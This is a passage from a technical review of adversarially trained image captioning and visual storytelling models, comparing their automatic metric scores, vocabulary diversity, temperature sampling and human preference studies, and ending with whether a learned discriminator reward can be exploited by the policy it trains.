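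On MSCOCO, CIDEr fell from 102.0 to 79.5. Most of that drop could be harmless, because a policy that wrote exactly as people do would score about 84.9. Writing like people does not explain the low score on Flickr30k, where the adversarial captions scored less than a third as high as human captions. Dai and colleagues do not explain this result, but Flickr30k has far fewer images than MSCOCO, so the evaluator may have had too little data to give useful rewards.

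The fall in SPICE is also hard to dismiss, because the metric does not depend on shared phrases. On MSCOCO, human captions scored higher on SPICE than the cross-entropy model's captions, but the adversarial captions still scored lowest.

Shetty and colleagues saw a similar fall on MSCOCO. With beam search, METEOR dropped from 27.2 to 23.9 and SPICE from 18.7 to 16.7. They attribute the drop to the rarer phrases in their adversarial captions.

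Adversarial training does not always cause a large drop. When Dognin and colleagues trained with a discriminator reward and SCST, CIDEr fell only from 101.6 to 97.5. It rose slightly, from 87.6 to 89.7, in simpler models without attention, the mechanism that lets a captioner focus on different parts of the image. Some of the drop in Dai and colleagues' results may come from using the evaluator in beam search rather than from the training.

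### Small gains for stories

AREL kept the scores of Wang and colleagues' story model the same or raised them slightly. Wang and colleagues trained four versions with slightly different settings.

| Training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| Ordinary GAN | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
| AREL, four versions | 13.2–14.1 | 34.9–35.2 | 29.3–29.6 | 9.1–9.6 |

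Wang and colleagues describe AREL as the best system on all metrics, but the cross-entropy model has the highest ROUGE-L. The largest relative gain is in CIDEr, on which most stories score close to zero. AREL leads the ordinary GAN by at most 0.6 points on CIDEr, and without repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether such a small difference is reliable.

These numbers rule out the kind of collapse that METEOR and ROUGE-L rewards caused, but they are not strong evidence that the stories improved.

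### More words and more new sentences

Adversarial captioners did clearly better on variety, which was the main reason for building them. *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) distinguishes local diversity, the ability to describe one image in many ways, from global diversity, the ability to use many different words across a set of images.

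Shetty and colleagues measured both on 5,000 test images, with five captions per image. The table gives their results with beam search.

| | Cross-entropy | Adversarial | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 1,085 | 2,176 | 7,253 |
| Captions not found in the training set | 44.3% | 72.5% | 95.1% |
| Different words per word written, for one image | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| mBLEU-4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

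mBLEU, in the last row, is the average BLEU between each caption and the others for the same image, so lower values mean more variety. Adversarial training doubled the vocabulary, but people still used more than three times as many different words. Variety among captions for the same image improved much less. The adversarial model closed only 0.08 of the 0.58 gap to human captions on mBLEU-4.

Shetty and colleagues also checked whether the models used each word as often as expected from the training captions. The cross-entropy model overused common words and underused rare ones. The adversarial model came much closer to human frequencies for single words, but the improvement was smaller for two- and three-word phrases.

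The AREL paper has no comparable vocabulary counts for stories, but it compares how often three common events appear. Parties made up 66% of all mentions of parties, weddings and graduations in the training stories, 57% in the human test stories and 77% in the generated stories. Wang and colleagues conclude that their models exaggerate whatever is most common in the data. They give no separate figure for the cross-entropy model, so the learned reward may not have caused the exaggeration, but it evidently did not eliminate it.

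### One caption at a time or five together

Shetty and colleagues designed their discriminator to judge five captions together and tested how much this mattered. All the models in this table used the same older image features, from the VGG network.

| Discriminator | METEOR | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 24.7 | 1,367 |
| Judges one caption | 17.9 | 812 |
| Judges five captions | 19.7 | 1,810 |
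| Judges five captions, with feature matching | 20.7 | 2,547 |

The vocabulary shrank by about 40% when the discriminator judged one caption at a time. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, a common problem in GANs where the generator keeps producing the same few high-reward outputs.

The experiment also weakens their explanation for the lower overlap scores. METEOR fell furthest in the model with the smallest vocabulary, so rare wording cannot have caused that fall. The captions probably matched the references less well for some other reason, such as describing the image less accurately. When Shetty and colleagues replaced VGG image features with better ones from ResNet, the METEOR score of the full adversarial model rose from 20.7 to 23.6.

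Judging single captions does not always reduce variety. Dognin and colleagues' discriminator also judged one caption at a time, but their policy's vocabulary grew when they trained it with SCST. When they used the Gumbel straight-through method, as Shetty and colleagues had, the policy used 10.1% of the vocabulary without feature matching and 8.6% with it, compared with 9.2% after cross-entropy training. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as on the number of captions judged at once.

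### Which words the models gained

To compare more systems, van Miltenburg and colleagues collected captions from nine research groups for the MSCOCO validation images. Seven systems used likelihood training, and the other two were adversarial captioners, one by Dai and colleagues and one by Shetty and colleagues.

| | Seven likelihood systems | Dai and colleagues | Shetty and colleagues | People |
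|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 598–1,334 | 1,922 | 2,611 | 9,200 |
| Different two-word compound nouns | 122–472 | 2,576 | 1,446 | 6,089 |
| Captions not found in the training set | 39–91% | 88% | 81% | 95% |

Both adversarial systems had larger vocabularies and used more compound nouns than any of the others. But one likelihood system, by Vinyals and colleagues, had the highest share of new captions of all nine systems, even though it used only 953 different words. A captioner can write many new sentences by recombining a small vocabulary, so novelty alone is a poor measure of how rich the language is.

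van Miltenburg and colleagues then sorted the words that a system could have learned from the training captions by how common they are. The adversarial systems used almost 90% of the most common tenth, while the others used about 60%. Dai and colleagues' system had an advantage only among the most common 20% of words, and Shetty and colleagues' only among the most common 60%. For the remaining words, all nine systems did about equally badly. No system ever wrote "elderly" or "toast", although each word occurs more than 200 times in the training data. This qualifies a claim by Shetty and colleagues, who had concluded that their gains were spread evenly across common and rare words.

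The adversarial systems' larger vocabulary also did not help them choose the right words for each image. When all five people describing an image used the same word, Dai and colleagues' system used it 76% of the time and Shetty and colleagues' system 71%. The likelihood systems ranged from 66% to 80%.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that the comparison is limited because only the two adversarial systems were designed for variety. The nine systems also differed in their networks and image features, so the table cannot show how much of the difference the discriminators caused.

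### Four rewards for the same captioner

Dognin and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the reward better. They trained the same captioner with cross-entropy, then continued training with CIDEr, a discriminator or both as the reward. They repeated each version from four random starts. Vocabulary here means the share of the 10,096 available words that the model used on the test images.

| Reward | CIDEr | METEOR | Semantic score | Vocabulary |
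|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 101.6 ± 0.4 | 26.0 | 0.186 ± 0.001 | 9.2% |
| CIDEr | 116.1 ± 0.2 | 26.9 | 0.184 ± 0.001 | 5.1% |
| Discriminator | 97.5 ± 0.8 | 25.6 | 0.190 ± 0.000 | 11.0% |
| Discriminator and CIDEr | 111.1 ± 0.7 | 27.1 | 0.192 ± 0.000 | 7.3% |

The CIDEr reward cut the vocabulary from about 930 words to 515, while the discriminator reward raised it to about 1,110. These differences are far larger than the spread between runs with different random starts, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The mixed reward kept about two thirds of the gain in CIDEr and had the highest METEOR and semantic scores, but it used fewer different words than cross-entropy training.

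The design of the discriminator made little difference. When Dognin and colleagues replaced their co-attention discriminator with one like that of Dai and colleagues, CIDEr was 97.1 and vocabulary 11.2%, nearly the same as before.

The semantic score is Dognin and colleagues' own metric. A separate model, trained on about a million captioned images, turns the photograph and the caption into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. Because the metric uses the photograph, it can in principle give a high score to a correct caption that shares no words with the references.

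However, the differences in the table are tiny compared with the variation among good captions. Five human captions for one tennis photograph scored between 0.146 and 0.251. For the same photograph, the words "tennis player ball" scored 0.115, more than a full sentence with one wrong word, which called the tennis player a flute player (0.100). This ranking isn't unreasonable, but it means that a high score does not require a proper sentence.

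Dognin and colleagues also tested the models on 269 photographs of objects in unusual places, such as a bed in a forest, to see whether they had learned to describe a scene or had only memorised which objects usually appear together.

| Reward | CIDEr | Semantic score | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 0.118 ± 0.001 | 2.8% |
| CIDEr | 45.0 ± 0.6 | 0.117 ± 0.002 | 2.1% |
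| Discriminator | 41.0 ± 1.6 | 0.124 ± 0.000 | 3.2% |
| Discriminator and CIDEr | 45.8 ± 0.9 | 0.122 ± 0.002 | 2.8% |

CIDEr fell by more than half for every version. For an image of a car stuck on top of a roadside barrier, the cross-entropy and mixed-reward models both generated "a black car parked on the side of the road", and the CIDEr-trained model generated almost the same caption. The network's design mattered more than the reward. Without attention, CIDEr was between 30 and 34 for every reward.

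The discriminator raised the semantic score on these images, but that score is least trustworthy here because human captions scored lower than machine captions. Dognin and colleagues think this may be because some words were missing from the data used to train the metric.

### Variety from mistakes

A vocabulary count includes every new word a captioner uses, even when the word is wrong. Calling one dog a "puppy" and another a "horse" adds two words to the total. Counts of new sentences have the same weakness, and mBLEU even improves when some of the captions for an image describe something else.

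Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, therefore measured diversity and accuracy together. Their diversity measure starts with the CIDEr similarity between every pair of captions for an image. From this table of similarities, they calculate a ratio $r$, which shows how far a single theme dominates the set. For $m$ captions, the diversity score is

$$\text{div} = -\log_m r.$$

Diversity is 0 when all ten captions are identical ($r$ = 1) and 1 when they have nothing in common ($r$ = 1/10). This diversity score had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of diversity. Wang and Chan measured accuracy by the average CIDEr against the human captions, a score that still penalises correct but unusual wording.

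Wang and Chan got the largest vocabularies by sampling words at random from the cross-entropy models, but the sentences were often not fluent or not about the image. Dai and colleagues' method was among the closest to human captions on the two measures combined. But a captioner trained on a weighted mix of cross-entropy and CIDEr did about as well. Wang and Chan conclude that the two approaches are equally satisfactory, so a discriminator was not necessary for this balance.

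### Changing the temperature

There is an even cheaper way to get varied captions, which requires no new training. When a model samples its next word, the user can set a temperature $T$ that changes each word's probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.2. At $T = 1$, these values stay the same. At $T = 1/3$, they become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the model writes "dog" much more often.

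Shetty and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1/3. Their adversarial policy was trained at this temperature and could adapt to it, but the same temperature removes much of the variety from an ordinary cross-entropy model's captions. Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, trained a similar cross-entropy model and sampled from it at several temperatures. Each model generated five captions per image, and the METEOR and SPICE scores are for the caption to which it assigned the highest probability.

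| Model | METEOR | SPICE | mBLEU-4 | Different words used | New captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues, cross-entropy | 26.5 | 18.6 | 0.68 | 1,460 | 55.2% |
| Shetty and colleagues, adversarial | 23.6 | 16.6 | 0.51 | 2,671 | 79.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.33$ | 26.6 | 18.7 | 0.65 | 1,219 | 58.3% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.5$ | 26.0 | 18.3 | 0.47 | 1,683 | 75.6% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 0.8$ | 24.0 | 16.6 | 0.21 | 3,206 | 94.4% |
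| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | 21.4 | 14.4 | 0.08 | 4,875 | 98.7% |

At a setting of 0.33, the new model behaved much like Shetty and colleagues' baseline, which suggests that the comparison is fair. At 0.8, it matched or beat the adversarial model on every measure. An ordinary captioner at a different setting could therefore produce most of the variety that seemed to come from adversarial training.

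More variety is not always better. In the last row, at a temperature of 1, captions for the same image overlapped less than human captions do (an mBLEU-4 of 0.08 against 0.20). They also had the lowest METEOR and SPICE scores in the table, so much of the extra variety probably came from errors.

Luo and Shakhnarovich did not vary the temperature of the adversarial model. Their result shows that cross-entropy training can match its published scores, but the adversarial model might also have done better at another temperature. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues varied the temperature of both kinds of model in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), for text without images. They found that likelihood training gave a better balance of quality and variety throughout, even though they had tried six times as many settings for their GAN. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) repeated this kind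 of test with a newer adversarial model and reports a much smaller gap. The adversarial model was slightly more consistent across a whole text but less consistent within short stretches.

Luo and Shakhnarovich found that CIDEr-trained captioners balanced accuracy and variety worse than cross-entropy captioners with every sampling or search method they tried, so adjusting the temperature does not make up for CIDEr's weakness as a reward. A discriminator reward therefore has an advantage over a CIDEr reward in variety, but probably little or none over cross-entropy training with a well-chosen temperature. Dognin and colleagues did not test different temperatures, so their results do not show whether the cross-entropy model could have reached a vocabulary of 11% with the same accuracy.

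### Newer tests of variety

*CaptionSmiths* (2025), which presents a captioner with adjustable levels of detail, found that its comparison captioners still used a narrow range of words on MSCOCO. The paper suggests that this may make it harder to identify an image from its caption.

Researchers have also added measures that depend less on exact wording. *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) uses mBLEU-4, but also converts each caption into a vector representing its meaning and measures the distance between the vectors. Captions picked at random would score highest, so the paper treats their score as an upper limit and checks separately whether the captions fit the image.

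Automatic tests of word choice cannot establish whether a caption is true. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) describes a model that uses simple or advanced words on request and a program that checks its captions against word lists. The model's captions for a photograph of an aeroplane passed this check, but they included the phrase "flying high", which the photograph does not confirm.

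## What human judges preferred

Several groups asked people to compare captions and stories from adversarially trained systems with other machine text or with human writing. Some judges picked the better of two texts, some considered only accuracy, some tried to identify the human author, and others gave ratings. A system can do well on one test and poorly on another.

### Captions

Dai and colleagues showed 30 people photographs, each with two captions, and asked them to choose the better caption. Each caption came from a person, the cross-entropy model or the adversarial model. In about 3,000 answers, people preferred the adversarial model's caption to the cross-entropy model's 61% of the time. A model whose captions people liked as much as human ones would win about half of its comparisons with human captions. The adversarial model won just over 24% of these comparisons, and the cross-entropy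 model won 9%.

If each of the three pairings received about 1,000 answers, the standard error of the 61% figure is about 1.5 percentage points, so the lead over an even split is very unlikely to be chance. But the answers came from only 30 judges, about 100 from each, so the result depends on their taste. The question also did not separate accuracy from style, so a judge could choose a caption because it was livelier, more detailed or more correct.

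Another human test from 2017 measured only accuracy. It used the captioner whose discriminator scores five captions together. For each of 482 images, five crowd workers chose the more correct and relevant of two descriptions, or answered that the two were the same.

| Captions written with | Majority for adversarial | Majority for cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.9% | 34.8% |
| Sampling | 35.7% | 33.2% |

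With beam search, the adversarial model won on about 178 images and the cross-entropy model on about 168. If people had no preference, chance would produce a gap of ten images or more over half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points in favour of the cross-entropy model to about 10 in favour of the adversarial one.

The same system's METEOR score had fallen after adversarial training, but the workers' near-tie showed no matching loss of accuracy, so METEOR probably exaggerated the damage. The workers saw no clear gain in accuracy either. Adversarial captions may read better without describing the image better, which would reconcile this near-tie with the 61% result. Nobody tested that explanation directly, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

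Dognin and colleagues showed five workers an image with three captions, one each from a cross-entropy model, a CIDEr-trained model and a GAN. The workers rated each caption from one to five and then chose the best. Dognin and colleagues conclude that people preferred captions from GANs trained with SCST.

They also report average ratings for four ensembles, which combine the word probabilities of separately trained models. The highest rating went to an ensemble whose reward included CIDEr.

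| Training of the ensemble | Average rating | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| SCST, discriminator and CIDEr | 3.44 | 0.194 |
| SCST, discriminator only | 3.29 | 0.193 |
| Gumbel, soft version | 3.14 | 0.191 |
| Gumbel, straight-through with feature matching | 3.24 | 0.180 |

The first two ensembles also used different discriminator designs, so the gap of 0.15 does not isolate the effect of CIDEr. Still, it provides no evidence that a discriminator works best alone. In the last two rows, the ensemble with the lower semantic score got the higher human rating, so the semantic score can also fail to match human preferences. Dognin and colleagues do not give the number of images, so readers cannot calculate how reliable these differences are.

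### A Turing test for stories

Wang and colleagues ran the main human tests of AREL on 150 stories from the VIST test set, with five workers for each story. In the Turing test, a worker saw the photographs with one human story and one machine story and decided which one a person wrote. They tested five models separately. They left out the METEOR- and ROUGE-trained models, which produced nonsense.

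| Model | Worker chose the machine story as human | Worker chose the human story | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.4% | 71.7% | 5.9% |
| BLEU reward | 23.4% | 67.9% | 8.7% |
| CIDEr reward | 13.8% | 80.3% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary GAN | 34.3% | 60.5% | 5.2% |
| AREL | 38.4% | 54.2% | 7.4% |

AREL did best, gaining 16.0 points over cross-entropy training, while the ordinary GAN gained 11.9. The GAN therefore achieved about three quarters of AREL's improvement without the Boltzmann distribution or the link to inverse reinforcement learning.

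Wang and colleagues write that AREL fooled nearly half of the workers (45.8%), adding the 7.4% who answered "unsure" to the 38.4% who chose the AREL story. But an unsure worker has not mistaken a machine story for a human one. Elsewhere in the paper, when comparing human judgements with automatic metrics, Wang and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which would give AREL a score of 42.1% here.

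Excluding unsure answers, workers picked the AREL story 41.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the GAN and 23.8% for the cross-entropy model. A perfect imitation would get 50%. AREL came closest, but workers could still tell its stories from human ones more often than not.

One AREL story fooled three of the five workers who judged it, while another fooled only one. The photographs for the second story showed a band, which the human author nicknamed "very loud band" in a more amusing story. Wang and colleagues say the AREL version lacked emotion and imagination.

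### How certain the Turing test results are

With 150 stories and five workers, each model received 750 judgements. If all of them were independent, the uncertainty of the gap between two models with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ would follow from

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{750}}}.$$

The value $z$ gives the gap in standard errors. Researchers usually treat a gap as statistically significant if $z$ is above about 2.

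The gap between AREL and the cross-entropy model is 0.160, with a standard error of 0.0234, so $z$ is about 6.8. The gap between AREL and the GAN is 0.041, with a standard error of 0.0248, so $z$ is about 1.65. If AREL and the GAN were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The judgements were not fully independent, because five workers judged the same story. An unusually good or bad story affects all five answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about one story, the variance grows by a factor of

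$$1 + (5-1)\rho.$$

Wang and colleagues do not report this correlation, but a few values show its effect.

| Correlation $\rho$ | AREL against cross-entropy | AREL against GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z$ = 6.8 | $z$ = 1.65 |
| 0.2 | $z$ = 5.1 | $z$ = 1.2 |
| 1 | $z$ = 3.1 | $z$ = 0.7 |

In the last row, the five workers always agree, so 750 answers contain no more information than 150. Even then, AREL's lead over cross-entropy training is significant, but its lead over the GAN is not significant in any row.

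Each worker also answered several questions, so one careless or unusually sharp worker could affect many answers. The calculation doesn't account for this, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Using the same photographs for every model could have reduced that uncertainty slightly, because no model would then have had an easier set.

### Choosing between two machine stories

In a second test, workers compared two machine-generated stories for the same photographs on three criteria. Relevance meant describing the images accurately and covering the main objects. Expressiveness combined coherence, grammar, style and a lack of repetition, although on the survey form workers only chose which story was "more coherent". Concreteness meant saying what is in the images instead of making very general remarks.

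The table gives the share of answers for AREL first and the share for its opponent second. The remaining answers were ties.

| AREL against | Relevance | Expressiveness | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7% – 25.1% | 66.1% – 18.8% | 63.9% – 20.3% |
| BLEU reward | 55.8% – 27.9% | 59.1% – 26.4% | 60.1% – 26.3% |
| CIDEr reward | 56.1% – 28.2% | 59.1% – 26.6% | 59.5% – 24.6% |
| Ordinary GAN | 52.9% – 35.8% | 48.5% – 32.2% | 49.8% – 35.8% |

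AREL won all twelve comparisons. These results are better evidence than the Turing test that AREL beats the GAN. A direct comparison can reveal a difference that a Turing test misses, because each worker sees both machine stories instead of comparing one of them with a human story. If the 750 answers were independent, $z$ would be between 4.2 and 5.1 for the three criteria. If all five workers always agreed, it would still be between 1.9 and 2.3.

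The two tests ranked the CIDEr-trained and cross-entropy models in opposite orders. In the Turing test, judges recognised the CIDEr-trained model's stories as machine-written much more easily than the cross-entropy model's. But when judges compared each model's stories with AREL's, the CIDEr-trained stories did better than the cross-entropy stories on relevance, coherence and detail.

The survey instructions may have helped AREL. They showed workers a good story and two bad ones, one marked repetitive and the other too abstract. Both bad examples contained a sentence beginning "this is a picture of". Workers therefore knew which faults to penalise, and a model that avoided them had an advantage. The instructions were the same for every comparison, and the order of the stories was random.

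A story could also win without being good. In one pair on the survey form, both stories described a graduation, but one ended with the claim that everyone was "so happy to be married". Workers could prefer the other story even if they found it dull.

### The 2018 Visual Storytelling Challenge

The Visual Storytelling Challenge gave outside judges a chance to rate several systems on the same task. According to *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, the organisers used METEOR and ratings from crowd workers. The workers rated how far they agreed that a story

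- was focused
- had good structure and coherence
- was one they would share
- sounded as if a person wrote it
- fitted the photographs
- was detailed.

The AREL team took part, but a system called Contextualize, Show and Tell won. It uses one recurrent network to process the five photographs and five decoders to generate one sentence each, all starting from that network's final state. The average ratings of the system's stories on the six statements added up to 18.5, compared with 23.6 for human stories. On a five-point scale, that is about 3.1 and 3.9 per statement, so the winner's average was only just above the midpoint.

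*Visual Story Post-Editing* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports the ratings differently. In that paper, GLAC Net, another entrant, has the highest human score, and AREL has the highest METEOR score on the public test set. The two papers differ on which system people liked best, but neither ranks AREL first.

GLAC Net gives each decoder features of the individual photograph and of the whole series. Unlike AREL, it also passes the final state of one sentence's decoder to the next decoder, so later sentences can depend on earlier ones.

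### What people changed in AREL's stories

The edits people make to a story can also show what they dislike about it. *On How Users Edit Computer-Generated Visual Stories* (2019) describes a study in which 197 crowd workers made 4,810 edited versions of 962 AREL stories. The instructions told workers to imagine that the photographs were their own and they wanted to share the experience with friends. Workers had to keep the plot and point of view, so they could not write a new story.

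Hsu and colleagues collected another 10,095 edited versions of 2,019 GLAC stories and compared the two sets. Editors shortened AREL's stories from 43.0 to 41.9 words on average, but lengthened GLAC's from 35.0 to 36.7. The editors used more varied words in both sets.

Repetition probably explains the cuts. Hsu and colleagues divided the number of different nouns in each story by the total number of nouns. The average was 0.76 for AREL, 0.90 for GLAC and 0.86 for human stories. In one AREL wedding story, the bride and groom are twice "very happy to be married" and twice "pose for a picture". Editors also often replaced phrases such as "a boy" with "he", a link between sentences that is hard to produce with parallel decoders.

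Five judges then rated each story on the six statements from the Challenge, with a scale from one to five.

| Statement | AREL | AREL, edited by people | GLAC | GLAC, edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 3.49 | 3.59 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Coherent | 3.75 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 4.06 |
| Would share | 3.76 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Sounds human | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| Fits the photographs | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 3.99 |
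| Detailed | 3.76 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 4.07 |

GLAC's unedited stories scored higher than AREL's on every statement. Hsu and colleagues write that AREL's stories did not reach the quality of unedited GLAC stories even after people had edited them, which is true for five of the six statements. On the sixth, "sounds human", the edited AREL stories scored 3.89 and the unedited GLAC stories 3.82.

The ratings for the two systems come from separate test sets, and AREL's had only about a tenth of the 962 stories. A direct comparison on the same photographs would be stronger evidence. Still, GLAC's lead in the human ratings is consistent, whereas AREL scored higher on automatic metrics. When *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* tested both systems, AREL had a METEOR score of 35.2 and GLAC 29.5. AREL also led on BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr.

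Metrics and human ratings also diverged after editing. When editors improved GLAC's stories, the ratings rose on all six statements, but METEOR, measured against the original human stories, fell from 0.30 to 0.28. Across AREL and GLAC stories together, METEOR's correlation with the summed ratings was only 0.09.

Ratings from different studies are also hard to compare. AREL's six average ratings for unedited stories sum to 22.1 and GLAC's to 23.3. Both totals are well above the Challenge winner's 18.5, and GLAC's is close to the human stories' 23.6. The higher totals probably reflect more generous judges rather than a sudden improvement in quality, since Hsu and colleagues used the released GLAC model. A rating therefore means little unless the same judges also rate a human story or another system.

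### People preferred a hand-designed reward to AREL

AREL's advantage over other rewards in the 2018 tests could suggest that a story reward has to be learned from human stories. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, tried a different solution. They designed a reward from three parts, each for a quality that they thought readers wanted, and called their system ReCo-RL. For sentence $y_i$, the reward is

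$$r(y_i) = R(y_i) + C(y_i) + E(y_i),$$

where $R$ stands for relevance, $C$ for coherence and $E$ for expressiveness.

Relevance is a modified BLEU score for single words and two-word phrases. It gives extra weight to phrases that contain things people mentioned when they described the same photograph. The weight of a phrase is

$$W = 1 + \beta \sum_{o} F(o),$$

where the sum covers the things mentioned in both the phrase and the human sentences, and $F(o)$ is the share of all such mentions that $o$ accounts for. Suppose the human sentences mention a bride three times, a cake once and flowers once. The share for "bride" is then 0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the phrase "the bride" counts 1.6 times as much as "was very".

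Coherence is the probability that one sentence follows another, which a classifier estimates. Hu and colleagues built the classifier on BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it on VIST sentences. For negative examples, they paired sentences from two different albums.

Expressiveness penalises repetition. It compares the new sentence with all earlier sentences in the story:

$$E(y_i) = 1 - \text{BLEU}(y_i, \{y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\}).$$

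A second "I had a great time" would match the first exactly and get an expressiveness reward of zero. AREL's sentence-by-sentence reward does not penalize this repetition.

Hu and colleagues trained their generator first on likelihood, then on likelihood and the new reward together. They compared ReCo-RL with four other systems on 500 sets of photographs. Three workers judged each pair of stories on relevance, coherence and expressiveness, and 862 workers took part. The first number in each cell is the share of judgments that favored ReCo-RL.

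| ReCo-RL against | Relevance | Coherence | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | 62.2% – 27.6% | 58.7% – 31.3% | 58.6% – 32.4% |
| HSRL | 53.8% – 36.1% | 51.9% – 38.0% | 53.3% – 38.6% |
| Likelihood only | 64.1% – 27.0% | 57.7% – 34.3% | 61.0% – 30.5% |
| BLEU reward | 74.5% – 17.6% | 72.3% – 18.9% | 71.5% – 19.5% |

HSRL is another reinforcement learning system, which encourages sentences to stay on one topic. The last two rows use Hu and colleagues' own generator.

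People clearly preferred ReCo-RL to AREL. The three workers usually agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.78. This agreement makes each answer more trustworthy, but it also means that three answers about the same pair give much less information than three independent ones. Even if each pair counted only once, $z$ would be above 6 for all three criteria.

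ReCo-RL and AREL differ in their generators as well as their rewards. Only ReCo-RL's generator passes information from each sentence to the next. But ReCo-RL also beat a likelihood-trained model with the same generator by a similar margin, so its reward probably contributed to the judges' preference.

The workers were also asked about the same qualities that the reward measured. That is reasonable if readers value relevance, coherence and variety, but the test could not show whether the model's output had become worse in other ways, such as having less humour or a less interesting plot.

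ReCo-RL scored lower than AREL on METEOR, CIDEr, BLEU-4 and SPICE. The BLEU-trained model matched AREL's METEOR score and had the highest BLEU-4 score, but lost to ReCo-RL by the widest margins among human judges. Its stories repeated phrases such as "we had a lot of people there".

The hand-designed coherence score, a classifier's estimate of whether two sentences belonged together, also missed most of what human judges noticed. The BLEU-trained model and ReCo-RL nearly tied on this score, with 12.4 and 12.7 after multiplying by 100, but the judges preferred ReCo-RL's coherence by 72% to 19%.

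ReCo-RL's stories were still awkward. One began "today was a picture of the military officer" and later repeated the BLEU-trained model's phrase about having "a lot of people there". Workers preferred these stories to the alternatives, but they did not compare ReCo-RL with human writing.

### Ranking stories with and without photographs

*Knowledge-Enriched Visual Storytelling* (2019) included human stories in its comparison. Its system, KG-Story, finds objects and actions in the photographs, looks up possible links between them in a knowledge graph (a database of relations between things), and writes a story from the result. The paper's human tests used GLAC as the baseline, so they provide no direct evidence about AREL.

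For each set of photographs, five workers ranked five stories from best (1) to worst (5). In a second test, workers ranked stories the same way but could not see the photographs.

| Story | Average rank with photographs | Average rank without |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.85 | 2.62 |
| KG-Story, Visual Genome knowledge | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| KG-Story, OpenIE knowledge | 2.98 | 3.05 |
| GLAC | 3.05 | 3.05 |
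| KG-Story without a knowledge graph | 3.15 | 3.29 |

Judges ranked KG-Story significantly better than GLAC when they saw the photographs, but ranked the OpenIE version and GLAC almost equally when they read only the text. This suggests that part of KG-Story's advantage came from fitting the images. For one set of photographs, GLAC generated a reasonable Christmas story that mentioned snow, children and a baby. The relevant photographs showed none of these, but a judge who read only the text could not have known that.

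The human stories had only a small lead when workers could see the photographs. The paper suggests that readers had different ideas of a good story, since the instructions gave no criteria. Some may have preferred an interesting plot and others a detailed description. Careless answers could also have reduced the lead, because random rankings give every story an average of 3. The pay was ten cents per task, which did not encourage close reading. These ranks therefore do not show that machine stories had nearly reached human quality in 2019.

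AREL remained a baseline in later work. *Plot and Rework* (2021) compared new stories with those of AREL, GLAC and KG-Story, and gave human rankings more weight than automatic scores. Five workers ranked each set of stories and marked what they liked about the best ones and disliked about the worst. These reasons make the rankings more useful, because two stories can rank low for different faults.

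These preference tests date from 2017 to 2021 and did not include today's multimodal models, so they cannot show how AREL's stories would compare with current ones. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, still asks judges to assess both the quality of the text and its relevance to the images. It allows for reasonable imagination but expects the plot to fit the places and the order of events in the pictures. A fluent story from a newer model could still fail to match the images, as GLAC's Christmas story did.

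## Whether the learned reward can itself be gamed

METEOR and ROUGE-L have weaknesses that researchers can work out from the formulas. A discriminator can have weaknesses too, but they depend on its learned weights, so researchers have to look for them by experiment.

### Two evaluators that disagree

Dai and colleagues scored captions with two versions of their evaluator. The frozen version trained only against captions from the cross-entropy model, while the co-trained version kept training on the adversarial policy's newest captions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and human captions that fit the photograph should score highest.

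| Dataset | Captions from | Frozen evaluator | Co-trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | People | 0.527 | 0.626 |
| MSCOCO | Cross-entropy | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| MSCOCO | Adversarial | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| Flickr30k | People | 0.482 | 0.464 |
| Flickr30k | Cross-entropy | 0.465 | 0.439 |
| Flickr30k | Adversarial | 0.582 | 0.456 |

On Flickr30k, the frozen evaluator scored the adversarial captions at 0.582 and the human captions at 0.482. The co-trained evaluator scored the human captions higher, at 0.464 compared with 0.456 for the adversarial captions.

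The frozen evaluator ranks the adversarial captions well above human captions, which looks like a sign of gaming. The adversarial captions for Flickr30k scored far below human captions on CIDEr and SPICE, and people in Dai and colleagues' user study usually preferred human captions to adversarial ones. The evaluator is probably responding to something other than quality.

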